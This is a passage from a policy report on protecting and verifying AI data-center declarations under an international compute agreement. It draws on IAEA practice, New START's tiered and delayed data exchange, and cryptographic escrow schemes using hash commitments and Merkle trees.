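The IAEA has found tips of this kind hard to handle. Former IAEA official Tariq Rauf told Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026) that the agency can't independently verify intelligence and that the state supplying it often wants to remain anonymous. A tip may justify questions, but the agency needs more evidence before it can go further. A tip about a data center should be easier to test than one about, say, a stolen document, because inspectors can go to the building and count the chips.

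Other governments would see only the inspectorate's verdict. If the inspectorate reported that the example state's list was complete, they couldn't repeat the comparison to find out whether inspectors had worked carefully, missed a building or given in to pressure. The technical body in the MIRI draft avoids this problem by passing everything to the United States and China, but that gives both countries the list.

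Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. Only countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips, which would give countries that depend on imports a strong reason to accept an inspectorate. The incentive would be weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and for China, which is building its own industry.

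### Would the United States and China accept one?

In most bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and those of an international organization only 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an international organization's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

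Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organization modeled on the OPCW, but for a treaty with many members, and they set aside whether the United States and China would agree to it. Each country would probably want its own inspectors at the other's data centers, and those inspectors could tell their government where the sites were. Keeping the list inside an inspectorate would then protect sites from Iran or an armed group, but not from the rival each government fears most.

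This hardly matters for big sites, because the rival can find them by satellite. If the example state were a party to such an agreement, it could let the rival's inspectors into its 16 large and medium sites and allow only inspectors from third countries into the 24 small ones. The rival's inspectors would then see 93% of the declared computing capacity, and the rival would rely on the third-country inspectors for the remaining 7%.

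The rival might still refuse, because the small sites could train a forbidden model together and its own people would never see them. Third-country inspectors would be more convincing if they used instruments that both sides had examined beforehand. It would also help if the rival could use site codes to choose some of the sites for inspection, without learning their addresses, because the inspectorate couldn't then visit only sites that were sure to pass. This is still less than American or Soviet negotiators usually demanded, and there is no close precedent for either power accepting it on a matter it considers vital.

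Pressure from the parties is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected state has a great power as its patron. In a US-China agreement, the suspected state would itself be a great power. They propose that unusual readings from continuous monitoring of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments would also not have to reveal what their spies know. But automatic inspections would work best at sites that are already monitored. An undeclared cluster would have no monitoring equipment unless it had been discovered through power or export data.

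### Guarding the list

A list of 40 addresses fits on one sheet of paper, and an employee could memorize the 24 that matter most. Security software that flags large downloads wouldn't detect either. The inspectorate therefore has to limit how many addresses any one person learns, as well as protect its computers.

Hiring only from third countries excludes the rival's own officials, but an intelligence service can still bribe or threaten a neutral inspector. Staffing would also be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. They add that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would regularly lose employees who knew where sites were and might next work for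 a company or government interested in those sites.

Using a separate team for each region would reduce the damage a corrupt inspector could do. No region of the example state has more than five small sites, so one inspector could reveal at most five. Headquarters could check for duplicate serial numbers across the country using site codes instead of addresses, much as the OPCW codes the names of facilities in its files.

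The inspectorate could also have each address split between two custodians so that neither could read it alone. Suppose the number 7,342 identifies a site's position on a map. The state picks a random number, 2,915, and gives it to one custodian. It then adds the two numbers and gives the last four digits of the sum, 0257, to the other. Either custodian's number alone is equally consistent with every possible position. Together, the custodians can subtract 2,915 from 0257 and add 10,000, because the result is negative, to recover 7,342.

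With two custodians, either could block an inspection by refusing to cooperate or losing its number. Cryptographers have designed versions in which any two of three custodians can recover the address. The three might be the inspectorate and two neutral governments, leaving out the declaring state because it would have a reason to delay an inspection. Split custody protects against theft of the whole list, but it no longer protects an address once the custodians have recovered it and sent inspectors there.

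Storing the list on a computer with no network connection would prevent most remote hacking. Inspectors could look up one address at a time under supervision. More detailed records could stay at the sites they describe. The OPCW annex allows plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one facility to be kept locked up there, and an AI agreement could do the same with power and network diagrams. A thief at headquarters would then get the sites' addresses but not the power and network details that would help disable them.

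The declaring state could also audit the access log, in line with Daley's filterability proposal. The OPCW already keeps such logs, but its own oversight office audits them. A state that could see every lookup of its entries would notice if somebody had read all 40 in one afternoon. But a live log would warn it which site inspectors were about to visit. It might also show which building a rival had asked about, and so reveal something about the rival's intelligence. The inspectorate could release the log a few weeks after each inspection and leave out the reason for each lookup. Even a perfect log can't show whether someone who read an address passed it on.

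### Answering yes or no

The inspectorate could answer questions about individual buildings instead of sharing its list. A rival would submit the coordinates of a suspicious building and learn only whether it was declared. The rival could then ask for an inspection if the building was undeclared, or drop the matter if it was declared.

As with the site codes, a patient rival could use the answers to rebuild the list. In region 1, five of the 60 possible buildings are small AI sites, and a rival that asked about the buildings one at a time in random order would find all five after about 51 questions on average. Each answer would expose at most one building, but together the answers would show which buildings are AI sites, which the regional total was meant to hide.

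Questions about areas would reveal the sites far faster. If the rival could ask whether an area, such as the northern half of the region, contained any declared small site, it could halve the search with each answer. It would need at most six questions to find one site and 30 to find all five. The service should therefore accept questions about only one building at a time.

It also needs a limit on the number of questions. If a rival could ask three questions a year about region 1 and chose buildings at random, it would find a small site about once every four years, and on average two or three of the five within ten years. A rival with good satellite images would do better by asking about the most likely buildings first. The limit also has to cover all governments together. If five allies could each ask three questions a year and pooled the answers, they could check all 60 buildings in four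 years.

A safer service would report only whether the building violates the agreement. The reply would be "no violation found" for both a declared AI site and an ordinary warehouse, so the rival couldn't tell them apart. Only an undeclared AI site would get a different answer, and there is no reason for the agreement to protect such a site.

The inspectorate's visits and response times would also have to avoid revealing which buildings are on the list. If inspectors visited only undeclared buildings, anyone watching by satellite could infer that the ones they skipped were declared. Inspectors would have to visit declared and undeclared buildings equally often after a question, and take the same number of days to reply. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing private data. It could compare the coordinates with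 the list, so no employee would need to see either.

This narrower answer makes the inspectorate harder to test. If the service revealed whether a building was declared, a rival could ask about an AI site it had already identified and see whether the reply was plausible. With the narrower answer, a lazy or corrupt inspectorate could reply "no violation found" every time, and nobody would notice until a real violation came to light. The parties could arrange drills to expose this. A state would tell a neutral referee that it was leaving a small test cluster off its list, another government would submit the location as a tip, and the referee would see whether the inspectors found it.

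## Releasing data in tiers and with delay: the New START data exchange

Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their data directly to each other rather than to a neutral inspectorate. They agreed separately on what anyone else could see. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to replace START, worked the same way. It expired in February 2026, so its record also shows what happens to shared data when an agreement ends.

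### Who received which data

START's negotiators kept site coordinates out of the public treaty. On 31 July 1991, the day the two presidents signed START, their foreign ministers signed a separate agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The published list of START's *Associated Documents* marks this agreement as confidential. The public treaty gave the number of missiles at each base, but only the two governments received the base's exact position and a scale drawing of its boundaries, roads and entrances.

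Even in the confidential data, the two sides gave most coordinates only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, because Soviet negotiators worried that exact positions might have military value. At 50 degrees north, this places a missile silo somewhere in a rectangle of about 1.9 by 1.2 kilometers. An analyst with satellite images could find the silo in that rectangle and match it with its entry, but the coordinates alone were too rough for aiming a warhead at a hardened one.

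Under START, if two similar-looking facilities were within a minute of each other, the other side could ask for clarification or more precise coordinates. The same exception for data centers would undo rounding in the cases where it helps. Rounding coordinates to the nearest minute can hide a small site among similar buildings in a business park, but the exception would let the other side ask which building was meant. Rounding does not hide a campus with 500,000 chips, because nothing else in the rectangle looks like it.

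Both sides also sent notifications about particular events, such as moving a missile or starting work on a silo. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* sets out when either government could make their contents public. Either government could release most information, including the full data update every six months, three months after the activity ended. The country that had supplied the information could extend the wait indefinitely for relocations of mobile missiles and exercises that scattered them. Coordinates always had to stay secret, as did some entire notifications, such as requests to display mobile launchers to satellites.

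Under New START, the two governments exchanged a full database every March and September and sent notifications in between. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a government had five days to report that it had taken a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, and it had to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory. The advance notice helped the other side track the missile by satellite.

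The public was entitled to much less. Without the other side's consent, a government could publish only three totals about the other's forces: deployed missiles and bombers (limited to 700), the warheads counted on them (1,550), and all launchers and bombers, deployed or not (800). The United States gave an unclassified version of its own submission to anyone who asked, but it could no longer publish Russia's figures for each base, which START had allowed it to do after three months.

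### What inspectors learned on arrival

START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. New START counted the warheads on each missile. Inspectors received those numbers only after they reached the base, when their hosts briefed them on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked its warhead count.

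The hosts therefore had to state all their figures before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose. If the hosts understated the load on 10 of a base's 50 missiles, the inspectors had a one in five chance of choosing one of those 10. The inspectors saw the front end of only one missile, and the hosts could keep its warheads covered during the count.

START also let a host country wait until an inspection to supply a corrected site diagram if it had put up or demolished a building. A foreign government that never sent inspectors would have had an increasingly outdated diagram.

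### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped well before the data exchange did. Russia last gave notice of an inspection in the United States in February 2020, and in August 2022 it refused an American inspection, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Russia suspended its participation on 28 February 2023 and stopped sending notifications. When it also failed to send its March database, the United States withheld its own, though it still published its three totals in May. On 1 June the United States stopped most of its notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It continued to announce missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement required it.

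The US State Department (2025) concluded that without data and inspections it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. Russia had been close to the limit when it last reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an account of the treaty's expiry, adds that US government reports found no large-scale activity above the limits, although Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. Those judgments came from national technical means, which apparently let American analysts rule out a large violation from a distance but not a small one. They could do much the same for a country's AI sites.

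In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea but, according to FAS, apparently did not respond before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called for a new treaty instead. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way.

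Little has changed since. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Trump wants a new agreement to include China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

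### What a state cannot take back

When the exchange stopped, each government still had all the data the other had sent. The United States could retaliate by withholding its next database, but it could not take back the earlier ones. A clause requiring the parties to delete their copies would not have helped much, because nobody can verify that a government has kept no copy.

Some of that information is now unreliable, since the number of warheads on a missile may have changed at its last maintenance, but the silos and bases have not moved. The data a country would most like to take back after a treaty collapses are often the data that stay accurate longest. For an AI site, that means the address more than the chip inventory, which becomes outdated when the owner replaces the hardware.

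Both treaties also required some disclosures before they took effect. The two sides exchanged START's first site diagrams in August 1991, more than three years before the treaty took effect. New START took effect about ten months after it was signed, but it required the two sides to exchange diagrams within 45 days of signing. If the US Senate had rejected New START, Russia would have kept the American diagrams.

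An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring no site data until the parties have ratified it. They could then exchange data in small steps, starting with sites that the other side can already see, so that a state would lose little if its partner stopped after the first step.

### Four tiers for AI compute

New START's tiers kept data from the public and third countries, but not from the rival state. For AI sites, a state could instead give the detailed data to an inspectorate and only regional figures to its rival. The table shows one such scheme and the cross-check each recipient could perform.

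| Reader | Data received | Available cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | National total | Comparison with company announcements and published estimates of chip sales |
| All parties to the agreement | Total for each region | Comparison with the sites that their satellites find in that region |
| Inspectorate | Address, capacity, chip type and maximum power supply of each site | Visits, and comparison of the list with tips about suspicious buildings |
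| Inspectors at a site | Floor plans and serial numbers | A count of the chips in each hall, and a comparison with the makers' sales records |

The public could check little with only a national total, but other governments could check more with regional totals. Suppose the example state had a fifth medium site in region 5 and left it out of its declaration. Foreign analysts would find five sites with about 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or 500,000 in total, in a region with a declared total of 440,000. Even if they had overestimated by 10%, the declared total would be too low. If they had only the national total, they would compare the 3.3 million they counted in large and medium sites with the declared 3.44 million and see nothing wrong.

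A careful government would hide the extra site in region 1 instead. The analysts would then count about 800,000 against a declared 750,000, and the government could attribute the difference to measurement error. The parties could close this loophole by also exchanging the coordinates and capacities of their large and medium sites.

Analysts would still be unable to detect a small site missing from the declarations, because it would fall within their margin of error, and only the inspectorate could check a suspicious building against the full list.

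If serial numbers must stay on site, inspectors can't tell whether the chips they are counting on Thursday are the same ones they counted on Monday in another region. One solution would be for inspectors to carry a device, never connected to a network, that holds the makers' lists of serial numbers for every chip sold to the country. The device would mark each number the inspectors found, without recording where. A number that turned up at a second site would show that the state had moved the chip, and a number missing from the lists would suggest smuggling.

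The inspectorate would have to clear the marks for chips that the state had moved with proper notice. Anyone who stole the device would learn which chips the inspectors had seen but not where they were. The device would be more useful to a thief who also had the inspectors' travel schedule, so the inspectorate should store the two separately.

Someone also has to check that the figures in different tiers are consistent. The parties can add up the regional totals and compare the sum with the public figure, but only the inspectorate can check each regional total against the figures for individual sites. It could certify that they match without revealing the site figures.

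The scheme depends heavily on inspectors being able to travel. FAS considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will move around one another's territory in the near future. It proposes that the countries cooperate on monitoring by national or commercial satellites, which could count missile launchers and track bombers. Satellites could also monitor the example state's 16 large and medium sites, but they couldn't replace visits to the 24 small ones. If the state expelled the inspectors, other governments would have only regional totals for the small sites, which they couldn't check closely.

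### What delay protects

Delay is separate from tiering, since a state can give every reader the same data but give it to some of them later. A three-month delay was long enough to protect much of the information in START's notifications, because a missile on the road in January was back at its base by April. A data center stays at the same address, so releasing that address late only postpones the risk of targeting.

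Delaying release gives more protection to information about current activity and readiness. An attacker who wants to strike while a backup generator is out of service has to do so before technicians repair it. If the data is released three months later, most such opportunities will have passed.

Recent expansion falls between the two, because delay hides it only temporarily. Suppose one of the example state's medium sites doubles to 200,000 H100-equivalents. An attacker who sees only year-old figures will rank the site too low for a year, but once the new figure is released, it will stay useful for as long as the address does. Delay therefore helps a country most when it is building quickly, because more of its capacity will be missing from the latest published figures.

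The table compares three lags. Construction times vary widely, so the last row assumes two years. The right-hand column shows how much computing an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do during the lag, at the rate in the MIRI draft.

| Lag | What it hides from an attacker | What he still learns | Operations by a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Current activity and most temporary weaknesses | Addresses and fairly recent capacity | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
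| One year | Also a year of new sites and expansions | Addresses of older sites and their past capacity | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Construction period of two years | New sites until they open | Addresses and capacity of sites in operation | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Even the shortest lag is long compared with a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A small hidden site could perform 19 times as many operations in three months. If inspectors had to wait that long for the data that would expose a violation, they would usually discover it after the model was finished, when its developers could already have copied it elsewhere.

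Delay was less dangerous under the nuclear treaties because most ways of breaking the limits were slow. FAS estimates that adding 400 to 500 warheads to American submarines would take many months, since each submarine would have to return to port, though loading bombers would take only days or weeks. The other side could still detect the submarine buildup before it was complete, even with a database that was a few months old. Delayed data could also give enough warning if a country had to build a data center before it could break an AI agreement, but a country that already has the chips could break the agreement within hours.

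A lag also gives a cheating government an excuse. If it has three months to declare a new site, it can build one secretly and wait to see whether anyone notices. If foreign analysts ask about the building on day 60, the government can say it planned to declare the site the next month. If nobody asks, it can leave the site out. If the lag were as long as the construction period, the government could give the same answer for two years, and claim that a hall already full of working chips was unfinished.

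START required notice when work on a new silo began. Under New START, a new silo counted as soon as its door was first installed and closed. An AI agreement could similarly require a confidential notice to the inspectorate when construction starts, and count the chips from the day they arrive. It could withhold the address from the public and other governments until the site opened. An attacker would then learn the address at about the time the site became worth attacking, while inspectors would already have seen the chips being installed.

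So the length of the delay should depend on the reader. The inspectorate needs data on new sites, transfers and activity immediately. Other governments could receive regional totals after three months and compare them with archived satellite images from the date the totals describe. They would find some violations later than with current figures, which is a reason not to make them wait a year. The public could receive national totals after a year. That delay would do little harm, because outsiders would find a national total hard to check even if it were current.

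### Declaring the largest sites first

A state could also declare its largest sites first. Scher and colleagues discuss this option for the first declarations under their proposed agreement. States would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30 days. They warn that declaring sites in stages gives states time to hide chips.

Under this option, the example state would declare its four large sites by day 10. Its medium sites have exactly 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so they would follow by day 40. The inspectorate would then have the addresses of sites with 93% of the country's capacity. The small sites have exactly 10,000 each and would not meet the second threshold, so they could presumably wait for the draft's ordinary deadline of 120 days.

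This order suits a state that worries about attacks. It first declares the sites that a capable attacker could have found without help. By the time the small sites are due, the inspectorate will have had a few months to train its staff and secure its computers, and the state will have seen whether its rivals declared their large sites honestly. If they did not, it could stop before disclosing the addresses most worth protecting.

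The small sites are also the easiest to empty. In the few hours before an inspection, a crew would have to remove more than 200 servers an hour, but with 120 days it would need to remove only about 11 a day, which would look like ordinary deliveries. The government could store the chips in a warehouse, declare nothing, and reinstall them after inspectors had finished searching.

The agreement could make this harder by banning unannounced chip transfers from the day it takes effect, before any site has to be declared. Chip makers could give inspectors their sales records on the same day, so that inspectors could later trace any chips the state had bought openly. Smuggled chips would not appear in those records, so the extra months would give a cheating government a real advantage.

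## Sealing site declarations until inspection: the 2019 escrow scheme for North Korea

A state that declares its small sites last keeps them secret for longer but also has time to empty them. It would lose that opportunity if it had to record every site on the first day, in a form that others could not yet read and it could not later change. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a record for a possible agreement with North Korea.

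Earlier American proposals had asked North Korea to start with a detailed declaration of the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon, and the places where it designed, built, tested and stored them. This would have given the United States a list of targets, which it could have kept if the talks collapsed. But the American government had publicly committed itself to verifiable denuclearization, so it could hardly accept an agreement without a useful declaration. Philippe and colleagues suggested that North Korean diplomats could instead hand over a short string of characters that would fix the contents of the complete list without revealing any of it. North Korea would then reveal its sites one at a time as the talks progressed, and the United States could check that each had been on the list from the start.

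An escrow usually involves a third party who holds something valuable until both sides have met their obligations. In this scheme, only the state holds the list, and the string prevents the state from changing it unnoticed.

### From tanks to warheads

The idea predates the North Korean talks. In the late 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other weapons in Europe. *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions*, a 1989 article in Arms Control Today, proposed an "envelope scheme" to minimize the data the two sides would have to exchange.

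The physicist Richard Garwin credited the envelope method to K. Jacob and worked out an electronic version, described in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (Garwin 1990). Each day, each side would send the other an encrypted file for every battalion, listing its weapons. Inspectors would pick a battalion at random, and its side would hand over the readable list and the key. The inspectors would encrypt the list themselves, check that the result matched the file they already had, and then search the battalion's area. If a tenth of the weapons there were missing from the list, the first 23 they found would have about a 90% chance of including an unlisted one. Inspectors could also name a point on the map, and the other side would have to say which battalion was responsible for it.

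Garwin noted that the sender could protect against someone breaking the code by deleting every other character of the encrypted file. Nobody could then recover the list, even with the key, but inspectors could still compare a readable list with the remaining characters.

In *Tags*, a 1990 chapter on marking permitted weapons so that inspectors could recognize them, Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin warned that such a system must not help anyone locate weapons in real time, because this could expose the weapons to a pre-emptive attack. They suggested that cryptography could imitate a neutral judge who kept a secret roster and answered only yes or no to questions such as whether tank number 1197 was allowed in zone 2.

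A 2005 study by the US National Academies applied the sealed envelope to nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons*, its chapter on warheads, explains that if a state declares totals first and details later, the other side has to wait until the end of the process for figures it can trust, because totals are much easier to falsify. By then it has missed years of chances to confirm what the state built and dismantled. The study proposed that states exchange complete, itemized declarations early but in sealed form, and open only small samples. It compared this to a sealed bid at an auction, except that only the bidder can open the envelope.

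Sealing also forces a state to decide earlier whether to cheat. A government that declares a total this year and addresses in five years can invent addresses to fit the total. If it has to seal the addresses now, it must decide what to falsify before it knows which records inspectors will open. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) added that states could seal their inventories before any treaty existed and use the records years later to prove a warhead's history.

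### How to seal a list of sites

The scheme relies on hash functions, which turn any data into a short fingerprint, or hash. A small change in the data produces a completely different hash. MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet's Integrity* (2012) illustrates this with the sentence "My dog has fleas", whose hash changes beyond recognition if "dog" becomes "cog". With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover unknown data from its hash or find two pieces of data with the same hash. Modern hashes are typically 256 or 512 bits long. A 256-bit hash takes up 32 bytes, or 64 characters on paper.

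A state can therefore write down a site's details, hash them and publish only the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment. They call it "hiding" if nobody can read the record before the state reveals it, and "binding" if the state cannot change the record after publishing the hash. The state opens the commitment by revealing the record, and anyone can then hash it and check that the result matches the published hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) proposes the same tool for AI companies, which could commit to facts about a model, such as its training data, and open the commitment to a regulator.

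Philippe and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which lets the state open one record at a time. If the state hashed its whole list as a single document, it could open only the whole list. With four sites, the state first hashes each record separately. It joins the hashes of sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same for sites 3 and 4. It then joins and hashes those two results to produce a single hash, called the root, and publishes only that.

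To open site 4, the state reveals that site's record, the hash of site 3 and the joint hash of sites 1 and 2. Inspectors hash the record, combine the result with the other two hashes in the same order the state used, and check that the final hash matches the published root. They learn nothing about the other three sites.

Philippe and colleagues laid a grid over North Korea with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, the precision that existing treaties use for coordinates. The grid covers seven degrees by six, so it has 7 × 6 × 60<sup>2</sup> = 151,200 points, about 1.9 kilometers apart from north to south and 1.4 from east to west. Each point has its own leaf, or end node, in the tree, which holds either the record of a site or a statement that there is none. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the leaves would hold the statement that there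 is no site.

A point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, give the route from the root to its leaf, one digit for each branching. The state can't later move a site to another leaf or put two different answers in the same leaf. It can open a leaf by supplying 18 hashes, one for each level, totaling 576 bytes.

Records can also have layers. In Philippe and colleagues' example, the outer layer gives a storage site's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of an inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material at the site. The state could open the outer layer when it first acknowledges the site and the inner one just before inspectors arrive.

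The other side cannot verify a list of sites from the root alone. North Korea could hand over 64 random characters, and the Americans would not know until they asked it to open a site. A state that refused to open anything would reveal that it had something to hide or had never made a list, but not where its sites were. If the agreement collapsed, the other side would keep the records already opened and a root it could not use to find the remaining sites. The parties to New START had no such protection because they gave each other full databases.

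### Why each record needs a secret random number

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. Site records are easy to guess because a site could be in only a limited number of places. If a record contains only one of the 151,200 grid points, an attacker who has its hash can hash every possible record and see which one matches. At a million hashes a second, which an ordinary computer can manage, this takes less than a fifth of a second. If the record also gives the site's capacity as one of 500 round figures, it takes about 76 seconds.

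MIT Technology Review describes the same attack on passwords leaked from LinkedIn. The attackers could not reverse the hashes, so they hashed huge lists of common words and compared the results with the leaked ones.

The remedy is to add a long secret random number to each record before hashing it. With 256 random bits, an attacker who guesses the location correctly must also find the right number among about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities to get a match. Empty leaves need random numbers too. When the state opens one leaf of the map, it also reveals the hash of the leaf beside it, a hash covering the next two, and so on up to a hash covering half the tree. Without random numbers in the empty leaves, an attacker could calculate what each of these hashes would be if all the leaves beneath it were empty, and a match would rule out a whole area of the country.

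The inspectors choose a second random number, which is not secret, shortly before the state seals the list, and the state has to include it in every record. Since the state couldn't have known the number earlier, it must have produced the commitments after receiving it, so it can't pass off an old declaration as a current one.

The state has to store all the records and secret numbers. If it loses them, it can't open its own declaration, and the agreement should treat that as a refusal to open it. Sealing means there are no foreign copies to steal, but the state still has to guard its own records and numbers, because a spy who copies them has the full target list.

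### Opening sites in the example state

AI sites share many features with the North Korean ones. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns AI chips less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used, but say confidentiality-preserving technology could protect both. They wrote in 2025, before drones hit data centers in the Gulf and Russia.

The example state has 40 sites. A five-level tree holds only 32 records, so the state needs a six-level tree, which has 64 leaves, 24 of them blank. To open one site's record, the state supplies the record, its random number and a 192-byte proof made up of six 32-byte hashes.

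The records in this tree are numbered without regard to geography, so a record's position doesn't reveal where the site is. The state can then open the layers of a record as an inspection proceeds. Inspectors name record 17, and the state opens an outer layer that gives only the region and the capacity. It opens the address once they have arrived in the region, and the serial numbers when they reach the site. Because the address has been fixed since the day of the declaration, the hosts can't take inspectors to a different site with a more favorable number of chips, as they could if the records were only codes.

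Suppose four of the 40 records are false, perhaps because the sites hold more chips than the state declared. Inspectors draw eight records at random and visit those sites. They miss all four false records only if all four are among the 32 that stay sealed:

32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 ≈ 0.39

So they have about a 61% chance of finding at least one. The National Academies give the general formula. With *N* records, of which *M* are false and *n* are opened, the chance of finding at least one false record is

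P = 1 − [(N − M)! (N − n)!] / [(N − M − n)! N!]

The table shows how this chance grows if inspectors draw eight new sites every year and the state cannot correct its old records.

| Year | Sites opened so far | Chance of having found at least one of four false records | Chance of having found a single false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 61% | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 88% | 40% |
| 3 | 24 | 98% | 60% |
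| 4 | 32 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The inspectors know every address by the end of the fifth year, so the scheme only delays the exposure of the sites. It also lets the state stop at any point if its rival misbehaves.

The National Academies were more optimistic because they had larger numbers in mind. In one case they describe, a country has 500 missiles and puts extra warheads on 100 of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles have a 90% chance of catching it, and 98% of the records stay sealed. If a fifth of the example state's records were false, inspectors would need to open nine records to have the same chance. That is almost as many inspections, but it reveals 23% of the sites, so sampling protects a long list much better than a short one.

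The value of a clean result also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand, so a suspicious rival, which has the most reason to demand a declaration, will be the slowest to trust it. The National Academies also give a formula for how much a verifier's confidence should rise. If a government starts out 90% sure that the state is honest, and the only alternative it considers is four false records, eight clean inspections should make it about 96% sure. If it starts at 50%, it should end at 72%.

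The state could reduce its exposure by sealing only the records of its 24 small sites. It would open the records of its 16 large and medium sites on the first day, because a capable attacker can find those sites anyway, and let inspectors draw from the small ones. If inspectors stopped after 12, the records of the other 12 small sites would remain sealed. The inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if there were four, but only a 50% chance if there were one. Whether a 50% chance is enough depends on how much harm one small site could do.

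### Random draws or the state's own order

Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might want to choose the order of inspections, starting with sites that the United States already knew about or that were less sensitive. This approach suits a negotiation in which the two sides trade small concessions. They also note that random selection would give the United States more confidence.

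The difference is large in the early years. If the example state chose the order, it could open its 36 honest records first. Inspectors would visit eight sites a year for four years and find nothing wrong, then reach all four false records in the fifth. By then the state might have made those records true by moving the extra chips out, or left the agreement.

As a compromise, the state could choose four of the eight sites each year and the inspectors could draw the other four at random from the rest. If the state chose only sites with accurate records, the inspectors would have a 39% chance of finding at least one of the four false records in the first year, compared with 61% if they drew all eight. The state could decide when to reveal some of its most sensitive sites, but could not be sure that a false record would stay sealed.

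Inspectors can make a fair draw by simply picking record numbers, because they can't infer anything about a site from its record number unless a spy has told them which site it belongs to. If the state feared such a leak, each side could commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the two sides could then add their numbers together to select the record.

### Proving whether a site was on the list

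Random draws cannot reveal a site that has no record. In *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a summary of the 2005 study, Fetter and Rusek conclude that available methods can verify declared stocks with high confidence, but that secret stocks and production pose the largest challenge. They estimate that China could confidently hide enough material for tens of weapons, and Russia enough for hundreds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise notes that monitoring known AI chips cannot rule out work in secret data centers.

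The map-based tree helps once someone suspects a particular location. If American analysts saw unusual activity at an undeclared place in North Korea, the United States could name the coordinates, and North Korea would open the corresponding leaf. If the leaf contained a site, both sides would plan a later inspection. If it was empty, a special inspection would have to show that nothing forbidden was going on there. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of being caught this way gives the state a reason to declare everything at the outset.

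To prove that a certain building was not on a sealed, numbered list of 40 sites, the state would have to open all 40 entries, whereas on the map it opens one leaf and reveals nothing about the rest. The state also cannot add the building to its declaration after hearing the question, which a government with an ordinary secret list could do.

The map also has a loophole, because nobody can see how many leaves contain sites. A state could seal 45 site records while claiming to have 40. If a rival found one of the five extra sites, the state would open its leaf and say that it had declared the site all along. A state could close this loophole by publishing two roots, one for the map and one for the numbered list, and writing each site's list number in its map leaf. It would then have only 40 numbers to use. Inspectors would notice a reused number once both leaves were opened, and they could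 check any opened leaf against the list record with the same number. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else, could confirm the number of sites without opening any leaves.

The grid may also be too coarse for a city. Several data centers can stand in a business park less than a kilometer across, and they would all share one leaf. The leaf should have a separate inner record for each site, with its exact address. Otherwise a state could declare one building and use the same entry to excuse an undeclared one next door.

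Every positive answer confirms a target, so the number of questions needs a limit, as it does with an inspectorate that answers yes or no. One option is to count each positive answer as one of the eight inspections allowed that year. The rival could then expose at most eight sites a year, whether it asked about buildings or drew records at random, and would have to choose between testing its suspicions and testing the list as a whole.

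Negative answers also need a limit, because each one would lead to an inspection of a building that may belong to someone with no AI chips. The agreement could require the challenger to show some evidence first, such as satellite images of new cooling equipment.

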